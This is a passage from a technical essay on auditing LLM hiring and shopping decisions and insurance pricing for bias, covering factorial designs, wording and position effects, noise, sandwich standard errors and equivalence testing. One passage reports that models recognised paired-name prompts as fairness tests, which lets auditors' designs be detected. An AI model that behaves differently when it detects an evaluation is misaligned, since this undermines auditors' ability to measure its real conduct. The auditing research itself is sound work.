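Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, varied the context much more. They work for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that the company has since replaced. They matched 10,800 invented software developers with 16 project descriptions and asked the model for a hiring score from 0 to 10. The factors included experience, skills, daily rate and reputation on the site, and the names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The levels listed in the paper multiply to 21,600 developers, so the design may not have included every combination.

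The average effects of a female name and an Arabic name were +0.002 and +0.001 points, and neither was significant. The interactions were larger. For a developer who fitted the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026. If the developer had too little experience, the effect was −0.026 + 0.071 = +0.045. If the developer had no reputation on the site, it was −0.026 − 0.068 = −0.094.

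Hoffmann and colleagues overstate effects of less than a tenth of a point when they conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. By comparison, too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, and a formula that adds up the effects of the features explains 90% of the variation in scores. The effect of gender was near zero for developers, but when the researchers repeated the test with copywriters on the same model, women got significantly lower scores on average.

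### Wording as a factor

An employer can phrase a prompt in many ways, whereas the wording of an insurance form is fixed. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote their questions in six styles, including a formal list, an emotional plea and a version full of typing errors. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but the emotional version made them larger and the formal list made them smaller.

Other models have been less stable. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) rewrote the résumés of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications. Even the models best at judging competence reversed a large fraction of their decisions. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the wording of the job advertisement interacted with race. Inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates,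 while phrases about cultural fit led some to rate them lower.

An auditor can measure the effects of wording by treating each change as a factor with two levels, present or absent. Mohammadi (2024) did this in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* for a choice between two flights. One cost $200 and took five hours, and the other cost $350 and took two. Ten edits altered only the wording or layout, for instance by replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or a comma with a semicolon. An eleventh change raised the price of the cheaper flight to $350. Mohammadi tested the models on all 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of these changes.

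With the original wording, the price rise cut the probability that a model called Muse Glimmer would choose the slower flight from 44% to about 3%. With all ten edits, it cut the probability from about 56% to about 10%. In log-odds, the effect of the price rise shrank from −3.25 to −2.50, although none of the edits changed what the flights offered.

Small effects can change direction depending on the wording. Mohammadi added "only" before "$200" in all 1,024 versions of the wording. The model became more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and nothing changed in the other 248. A researcher who tried a single wording could have reported any of these results.

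Someone auditing a hiring model can replace the price change with a change of gender. The 2,048 prompts then form 1,024 protected pairs, one for each wording, but they cover only one applicant. Crossing the ten edits with the 144 profiles from the earlier loan design would take 147,456 prompts, so the auditor may prefer to draw a few wordings at random for each context.

Every group must appear with the same applications under every wording. Vohra and Ravikiran report that they failed to do this in one reworded version of their hiring test, where Black names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points. Their schedule had given each application only some of the names, and the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording against 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to −0.01.

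### Which option comes first

A model may favour whichever option a prompt lists first. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied this in models that shop for people. They showed each model two similar products and added a sales phrase, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one of them. They put the phrase on product A in half of the trials and on product B in the other half, and in each case listed the product with the phrase first half of the time. They ran each of these four arrangements six times, which gave 24 trials for every pair of products at every price.

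GPT-4o, the older model that went through the full set of tests, chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so about 97% of the time. Balancing the order stops this tendency from favouring either product but can hide it, because a model that always picks the first product will pick each product exactly half of the time, which looks like indifference. The auditor should therefore also report the results separately for each position.

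The researchers measured the strength of a phrase as the price increase at which the model chose the product only half of the time. For GPT-4o, the low-stock warning was worth 6.1% of the price when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. The figure for both positions together was 1.6%, not the average of the two.

They also crossed three sales phrases in a 2 × 2 × 2 design and found no interactions, though with six pairs of products they could not rule out moderate ones. When they left out a phrase, they replaced it with a neutral sentence of the same length. Auditors of hiring models can do the same, so that adding a line to one résumé doesn't also make it longer than the other.

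Longer lists need more planning. Four applicants can appear in 24 orders, and if they also differ in quality, there are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to assign race and quality to the four places. Vohra and Ravikiran used *Graeco-Latin squares*, which balance both race and quality across the places. The table shows one such square, where 1 marks the strongest application and 4 the weakest.

| | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
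|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| Prompt 2 | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| Prompt 3 | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| Prompt 4 | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each race appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. As is usual with fractional designs, using fewer prompts limits what can be learned: these four alone cannot show whether coming first helps one race more than another.

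Being first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that position matters more.

Listing four applicants who differed only in their names failed as a test because the models always gave them equal ranks, which the instructions allowed. The models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of special care about race. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such prompts were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with none for prompts with a single application. An auditor should therefore send the two applications in a protected pair in separate conversations, which also keeps the first answer from influencing the second.

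### Repeated answers and changing models

Language models usually generate text partly at random, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how much. Setting it to 0 should make a model always select the most likely continuation, but in practice the answers can still vary. When Hoffmann and colleagues requested every score three times at temperature 0, 2.48% of the pairs of developer and project got different scores, with changes of up to a full point.

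The second and third runs took 345,600 of the 518,400 queries. Repeating a few thousand pairs would have shown just as well that the noise was rare, and the remaining queries could have tested other jobs or prompts.

The right number of repeats depends on the question. Suppose an auditor sends c contexts, each as a man and as a woman, and repeats every query r times. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in one answer, and τ the standard deviation of the true gender effect between contexts. If the contexts are a random sample, the standard error of the average gender effect is

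√[τ²/c + 2σ²/(cr)].

If repeated answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of σ = 5 points and the effect varies across contexts with a standard deviation of τ = 3 points, an auditor with 2,000 queries can compare two versions of each context in different ways. Testing 100 contexts with ten repeats per version gives a standard error of 0.37 points for the average effect, while testing 1,000 contexts once per version gives 0.24. New contexts therefore reduce the standard error more than repeats do, although the auditor still needs some repeats to measure the noise.

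Testing whether one particular pair gets unequal treatment takes many more answers. If a model's answer for a borderline applicant is "yes" about half of the time, the auditor needs nearly 1,600 answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points. Reading the probability of "yes" directly, as Tamkin and colleagues did, avoids the need for repeated answers, but this probability is not available for many commercial models. Repeating a prompt also cannot show how much the answer depends on the wording, because every repeat uses the same text.

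The findings can also change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of job applications. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap.

As Mohammadi notes, a company can also change a closed model without announcing it, so an update may happen during an audit. If the audit lasts more than a day, the auditor should therefore block by date, finishing each block on the day it starts. Sending the same few prompts every day helps to reveal an update. If one happens, the auditor should separately analyse the answers from before and after it. An open-weight model, which the auditor can download, needs no such blocks as long as the software that runs it stays the same.

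Chupilkin sent the prompts to each model in random order and used a single hosting company for each model. These are sensible precautions, but a model could still be updated between the two prompts in a pair.

### Applicants who make no sense

Filling gaps in a text can produce absurd descriptions, such as "a 90-year-old child". Tamkin and colleagues removed questions about children and students to avoid this. Raters gave a sample of the finished questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for being sensible and well written.

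Some odd cases remained because every question was asked with all nine ages. The 70 questions include whether to approve someone to enlist or to adopt a child, and there are good reasons to hesitate if the applicant is 100. These cases count towards the average effect of age, so part of that effect may not be unfair. Giving each question its own range of ages would help, but the grid would then be incomplete.

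A language model also filled in the gaps and corrected the grammar. The texts read naturally as a result, but the two in a protected pair may differ in more than the protected feature. A simple program that swaps the relevant words and pronouns is safer, and comparing the two texts automatically will show whether anything else changed.

Varying rating and number of projects independently would have produced freelancers with a five-star rating and no completed projects, so Hoffmann and colleagues combined the number of projects, the rating and a quality badge into five believable reputations. This is one of the repairs for missing combinations described earlier. They therefore cannot separate the effect of the rating from the effect of having completed a project. They also left out Arabic women's names because few developers on the site have them, so they could not test how the model treats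 Arab women.

An extra sentence can also make a profile plausible. Chupilkin specified that all the job applicants could work in the country without an employer's sponsorship, so foreign citizenship did not imply a visa problem.

### Two queries per decision

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a much cheaper test that uses real applicants. The auditor scores an application, changes all its protected features at once to those of the advantaged groups, and scores it again:

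shift = s(x) − s(x′),

where x is the original application and x′ the changed one. If the first score leads to a rejection and the second would not, the method flags the applicant as harmed.

Barach tested this on two simple statistical models trained on public data about incomes and criminal records, not on a language model or commercial hiring software. In the income data, 0.9% of decisions harmed the applicant. The two scores already show which rejections would become acceptances, so a reviewer could find all the harmed applicants by reviewing only that 0.9%. Barach instead emphasises that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of them.

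Changing several features at once hides how much each one contributes. One rejected applicant, a woman over 40 from a racial minority, scored 28.1 before the change and 66.3 after it. Barach's explanation, which uses a simplified model, attributes 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, leaving nearly half of the 38-point gap unexplained. A full factorial design on these three features would take eight queries instead of two and give every main effect and interaction for that applicant.

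Effects can also cancel. If a program takes 10 points from women and gives 10 to people over 40, a woman over 40 has a shift of zero. The method can never flag someone who belongs to all the advantaged groups, because both queries are then identical. Barach defines those groups by their higher rate of success, but a group whose members are better qualified may succeed more often even if the program marks them down.

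Noise would be a further problem with a language model. If a model accepts an applicant 90% of the time regardless of gender, two answers will differ 18% of the time. Changing a résumé is also harder than changing a table of numbers, since gender can show in names, pronouns and memberships. The method misses any clue the auditor overlooks, and extensive rewriting may itself reverse the decision.

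A full grid can reveal a rule that affects none of this month's applicants, but only if the rule depends on features the auditor chose to vary, and its invented résumés may lack details that matter in real ones. Two queries per decision test the applications that people actually sent, so the auditor can also count how many of those people the program harmed without weighting the profiles. An employer could use the two queries to screen every application, repeat them for those it flags, and run the eight-profile grid on the cases that remain.

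## Regression tests on quoted prices

Journalists and regulators often start from a large table of quotes instead of a designed grid. They use *regression*, which fits a simple formula to the prices, to estimate how much more one group pays than another at the same level of risk. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) argue that such audits usually get their margins of error wrong because they treat the prices as partly random, when most pricing programs always give the same profile the same price. Their evidence comes from Illinois car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2017.

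### One schoolteacher in 923 zip codes

For ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, reporters obtained 30 million quotes for 44 driver profiles from a data company. The main analysis varied only the zip code of one profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. To measure risk, the reporters divided the liability claims that all insurers together had paid in each zip code by the number of insured cars there. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged on average over 10% more in minority zip codes, where most residents are not white, than in white zip codes with similar risk.

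The industry's main objection appeared in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017), written by the chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. In its example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 in claims and people who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in a white zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000. A fair insurer charges a 10,000-mile driver $200 in either zip code. That price equals the average claims in the white zip code but is twice the average in the minority one, so comparing prices with average claims makes the insurer look discriminatory.

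The objection is sound in principle. ProPublica thought that differences between each company's losses and the state's figures were unlikely to produce a consistent pattern of higher prices in minority areas. But it compared all 34 companies with the same loss figures, so a single flaw in those figures could produce the same false pattern for every company.

A better reply comes from California, where the insurer Nationwide had disclosed its own losses by zip code. When the reporters used these instead of the state's figures, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. This helps answer the complaint that state averages may not match a company's own losses, but not the one about mileage, because it still compares one driver's price with the losses of all kinds of drivers. Reporters can't easily repeat the check elsewhere because insurers don't release such figures, as ProPublica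 and Consumer Reports complained in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017).

As in Ong and Stoll's earlier study of car insurance quotes, the dispute is over the adjustment for risk, not whether the zip code affects the price.

### Residuals without noise

Huang and Hooker fitted this formula to each company's prices:

log price = a + b × minority + c × log risk + d × Chicago + residual.

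Here "minority" is 1 for the 104 zip codes where at least half the population is not white and 0 for the other 819. The coefficient b is the surcharge in minority zip codes, on a logarithmic scale. The *residual* is the part of the price that the other terms don't explain.

When quotes come from a fixed price list, the residuals in a regression are errors of approximation, the differences between a complicated price list and a simple formula. For example, if an insurer charges extra in one county and the formula has no term for that county, the formula will tend to predict prices there that are too low. Textbook regression instead treats residuals as chance, since a plot of peas might have yielded more in a better summer. But a teacher who asked for the same quote again would get the same price, so her residual would be the same too.

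This affects the standard error of b. Let X be a table with one row xᵢ for each quote and one column for each term in the formula. Let r̂ᵢ be the residual of quote i, and σ̂² the average squared residual. The two formulas are

classical variance = σ̂² (XᵀX)⁻¹

sandwich variance = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ r̂ᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹.

The standard error of each coefficient is the square root of its entry on the diagonal. The classical formula assumes that residuals are about equally large for every kind of zip code, so that σ̂² can represent them all. The sandwich formula keeps each squared residual with its own row and therefore allows the residuals to be larger in some places than in others. It assumes that the auditor drew the profiles independently from some population, so the randomness comes from the choice of profiles and the prices can be fixed. (Huang and Hooker use a variant called HC3, which gives extra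 weight to the residuals of unusual rows.)

Suppose an auditor compares average prices in 90 white and 10 minority zip codes, with no other terms in the regression. The table gives the standard error of the price gap for two patterns of price spread.

| Standard deviation of prices, white | Standard deviation of prices, minority | Classical standard error | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
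| $10 | $40 | $5.27 | $12.69 |
| $40 | $10 | $12.69 | $5.27 |

In the first row, a gap of $15 would look highly significant by the classical formula, at 2.8 standard errors, but it is only 1.2 standard errors by the sandwich formula. In the second row, the classical formula overstates the standard error instead. An auditor can't tell which way the error goes without calculating both standard errors.

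Both errors occurred in Illinois. The sandwich standard error was 0.69 times the classical one for one company and 1.78 times for another, and the two differed by more than 15% for 14 of the 34 companies. But the surcharge was significant for all 34 companies by either formula.

Statisticians developed the sandwich formula decades ago for noisy data with unequal spread. Huang and Hooker give a new reason to use it. They also acknowledge that the classical formula is not always wrong for fixed prices. The two formulas agree if the size of the residuals is unrelated to the terms in the regression.

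### Pass, fail or insufficient information

A conventional significance test is a poor way to decide whether an insurer complies. A gap of a few cents becomes significant with enough quotes, and even a large gap does not if there are too few. Huang and Hooker instead use *equivalence testing*, a method from drug regulation for showing that two products work alike.

The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least this large, in either direction, and the insurer passes only if the auditor can reject it. At the 5% level, the auditor can reject it if the whole 90% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies within the tolerance. The insurer fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance. If the interval crosses a limit, the verdict is insufficient information.

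The table applies this rule to three invented insurers, with a tolerance of $20.

| Insurer | Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Verdict | p-value for a gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | $3 | $3 to $13 | pass | 0.008 |
| B | $12 | $10 | −$4 to $28 | insufficient information | 0.23 |
| C | $40 | $6 | $30 to $50 | fail | below 0.001 |

A significance test would flag insurer A for a gap that the regulator tolerates, and would clear insurer B only because the data are poor. If B's estimate stayed at $12, the auditor would need slightly more than four times as many quotes to pass insurer B.

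The null hypothesis also determines who has the burden of proof, so Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption. Equivalence testing requires the insurer to prove that it complies. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) puts the burden on the auditor instead. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, and an auditor certifies a violation only on strong evidence that it isn't. Insurer C would be in violation under this rule too, but an auditor could not certify a violation by B without more data. For early warnings, the paper suggests a more sensitive test, which accepts more false alarms near the limit.

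For Illinois, Huang and Hooker set two limits. The ratio of prices between minority and white zip codes had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25, and the gap had to be within 5% of the average premium of $370, or $18.51. A company had to meet both, and all 34 failed. The estimated surcharges ranged from 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year. (The dollar figures apply each company's percentage to the same $370, so they are not differences in that company's own prices.)

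The unanimous result depends on the 5% limit. Under the ratio limit alone, nine companies would fail, 17 would pass and eight would be undecided, based on the published intervals. According to the paper, none of the intervals comes near the upper limit of 0.223 on the logarithmic scale, but State Farm's runs from 0.205 to 0.238.

The companies belong to 15 insurance groups, and some sister companies have identical results, so the 34 failures are not 34 separate findings. All of the results rely on the loss figures that the industry disputes. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

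The formula may also hide an interaction. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, although prices for property damage can vary. ProPublica analysed the city separately and found that Allstate Indemnity charged 42% more in minority zip codes in Illinois but only 1.5% more within Chicago. Huang and Hooker's formula allows for a different price level in Chicago but not a different surcharge, so b combines the surcharges inside and outside the city. In factorial terms, b estimates the main effect of minority zip codes, and the formula omits their interaction with Chicago.

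### Which variable stands in for race?

A regulator who finds a gap will want to know its cause. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 proposal for life insurers, would have required insurers with large gaps to fit a regression to their prices twice, once without race and once with it. If the coefficient of credit history, for example, changed when race was added, credit history had been acting partly as a proxy for race.

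The draft treats any such change, however small, as unfair discrimination. Adding a term to a regression nearly always moves the other coefficients slightly, so almost every variable would fail the test. By June 2026 Colorado had still not adopted any standards for quantitative testing, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

Huang and Hooker apply the same test to the coefficient of log risk, but flag a company only if the shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10%. Write φ̂ for the coefficient without the minority term and φ̂′ for the coefficient with it. Then

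Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′).

Both regressions use the same prices, so the errors in their coefficients are almost the same and largely cancel in the difference. Auditors who treat the regressions as independent leave out the last term, which accounts for this. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.02 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the difference is 0.003, but leaving out the last term gives 0.028.

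In Illinois, the correction made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. All 34 companies had a significant shift with the correction, compared with none without it, and 16 of them also exceeded the 10% threshold. Two passages in the paper give the number of newly identified companies as 17, but the table of individual results supports the abstract's figures of 34 and 16.

These verdicts add less to the surcharge results than they seem to, because any company with a surcharge must also have a shift. In least-squares regression, the shift always equals the surcharge b multiplied by the slope from a regression of the minority flag on log risk and the Chicago term. That slope depends only on the zip codes, which are the same for every company, and is about 0.092, based on the published figures.

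Whether the shift exceeds 10% depends partly on how closely a company's prices follow the state's risk figures. USAA Casualty is flagged with a surcharge of 9.5%, while State Farm is not flagged despite a surcharge of 25%. State Farm's prices follow risk more closely, so its larger shift is a smaller share of its risk coefficient.

The relation also casts doubt on the corrected standard errors. If we take the zip codes as given, the surcharge and the shift should be the same number of standard errors from zero. They are about 7 and 12.6 for Farmers Automobile, and about 9 and 4 for Garrison. Both measures are far above the cut-off for every company, so the count of 34 does not change.

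Another problem with Colorado's draft is that it tells insurers to estimate each customer's race from their name and address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race when they registered. They assigned each voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same zip code. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

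About a fifth of the voters whom the method classed as Black were white, and about a tenth of those it classed as white were Black. These errors alone would shrink the gap to $1.71, but the regression on estimated race gave $3.42. The errors were not random, because the method uses the address to guess race and the address also affects the premium. An auditor who uses estimated race therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. In a factorial audit of a form that asks for the protected feature, the auditor enters its value instead of estimating it.

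### False alarms across places

The sandwich formula still treats every zip code as independent evidence. But insurers often group neighbouring zip codes into territories and charge similar prices within each territory, so 923 zip codes may provide much less information than 923 independent observations.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, November 2026) uses simulated cities to show how geography can mislead an audit. Each city had 800 residents, each of whom received a good or bad decision. The audit compared people with similar qualifications and measured how often the person from the area with more members of the protected group got the worse decision. Some of these cases occur by chance even in a fair city, so the auditor needs a threshold above zero.

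In some fair cities, bad decisions clustered in certain areas for legitimate reasons, such as the local job market. Some of these clusters happened to overlap with areas where the protected group lived. A test that did not account for clustering flagged 15.9% of the fair cities instead of the intended 5%. In a separate set of runs, the false alarm rate rose with more data, from 11.0% with 400 residents to 21.4% with 1,600.

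Thresholds calibrated on cities without clustering also failed, wrongly flagging up to 21.0% of the fair cities with clustering. One fair city scored 0.0468, which was above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but below the correct threshold for its geography, 0.0508. An unfair city scored 0.0405, which was above its own threshold of 0.0396, but the borrowed threshold would have missed it.

Setting a new threshold for each city lowered the false alarm rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but it also reduced the share of unfair cities that a realistic audit detected from 27.4%, which was already low, to 22.4%. Someone also has to declare in advance how much local variation is legitimate. Allowing for finer variation can cause real discrimination to be counted as legitimate, and in one comparison it cut the detection rate from 46.6% to 14.6%.

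These rates may not apply to premiums because they come from invented cities and yes-or-no decisions, but the underlying problem does apply, so Huang and Hooker's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. A protected pair avoids this problem because both profiles have the same address.

### What a p-value means on a complete grid

The sandwich formula assumes random sampling, but the Illinois data are a complete table, with one quote for each pairing of 34 companies and 923 zip codes (34 × 923 = 31,382 quotes). If the question concerns only these zip codes, the fitted surcharge has no sampling error. The standard error applies only if these zip codes are treated as a sample from a larger, hypothetical population.

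The same is true of a full factorial design. Suppose a grid contains 1,000 protected pairs and the price differences have a standard deviation of €50. An auditor who queries a random 250 of them can estimate the average difference with a standard error of

(50/√250) × √(1 − 250/1,000) = €2.74.

When the audit includes all 1,000 pairs, the second factor is √(1 − 1) = 0, so the standard error is zero. Ordinary software still prints 50/√1,000 = €1.58, because its formula treats the pairs as a sample from a larger population.

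An auditor could make that printed figure as small as they liked by adding context factors that the insurer ignores, such as the colour of the car. Each added factor doubles the number of pairs and divides the standard error by √2. With one such factor, a gender gap that was 1.5 standard errors from zero becomes 2.1 standard errors from zero, and its p-value falls from 0.13 to 0.03, even though the auditor has learned nothing new about gender.

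A p-value can still have a clear meaning. If the answers are noisy, a permutation test gives the probability that noise and query order alone would produce a difference this large. If the auditor drew the contexts at random from a larger set, a p-value can support a conclusion about the rest of that set. It can't support a similar conclusion about levels the auditor didn't test if the tested levels were picked by hand, such as the ages 18, 25 and 32, because these are not a random sample.

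If the outputs are fixed and the auditor has queried the whole grid, a single unequal protected pair disproves unawareness without any test. A sign test can then only describe the pattern. If women pay more in 600 pairs and men in 480, the difference on this grid comes from the price list, not from chance.

### Direct use and gaps between groups

Huang and Hooker recommend sampling profiles with the same mix of risks as the insurer's real customers. This suits their question, because the coefficient b depends on which profiles are in the data. Their own example doesn't do this, because it counts each Illinois zip code once, however many people live there, and the driver is always the same teacher. A factorial design gives every combination equal weight, which suits a search for any direct use of a protected feature but not an estimate of what customers pay.

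Two hypothetical insurers show how the methods can give different results. The first never asks about race but charges more in certain zip codes where most residents are Black. The second charges women $50 more than men in half of all contexts and $50 less in the other half, and its customers are split evenly between the two halves.

| | Regression on a representative sample | Factorial audit of the protected field |
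|---|---|---|
| Charges by zip code | finds a racial gap, unless the formula accepts the zip code as a legitimate reason | has no race field to change |
| Charges women more or less, depending on context | finds an average gender gap near zero and passes the insurer | finds a $50 difference in every pair |

The second case resembles the 2020 audit of Italian car insurance, where an equivalence test on the average gender gap could have missed the unequal prices.

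A regulator with access to customer records could answer both questions from one set of queries. It would draw real customers at random and submit each customer's details once for each value of the protected feature. Differences between the quotes for the same customer would show any direct use of the feature, and a regression on only the quotes for customers' original details would measure the gap between groups. An outside auditor doesn't have these records and usually has to choose which question to answer.
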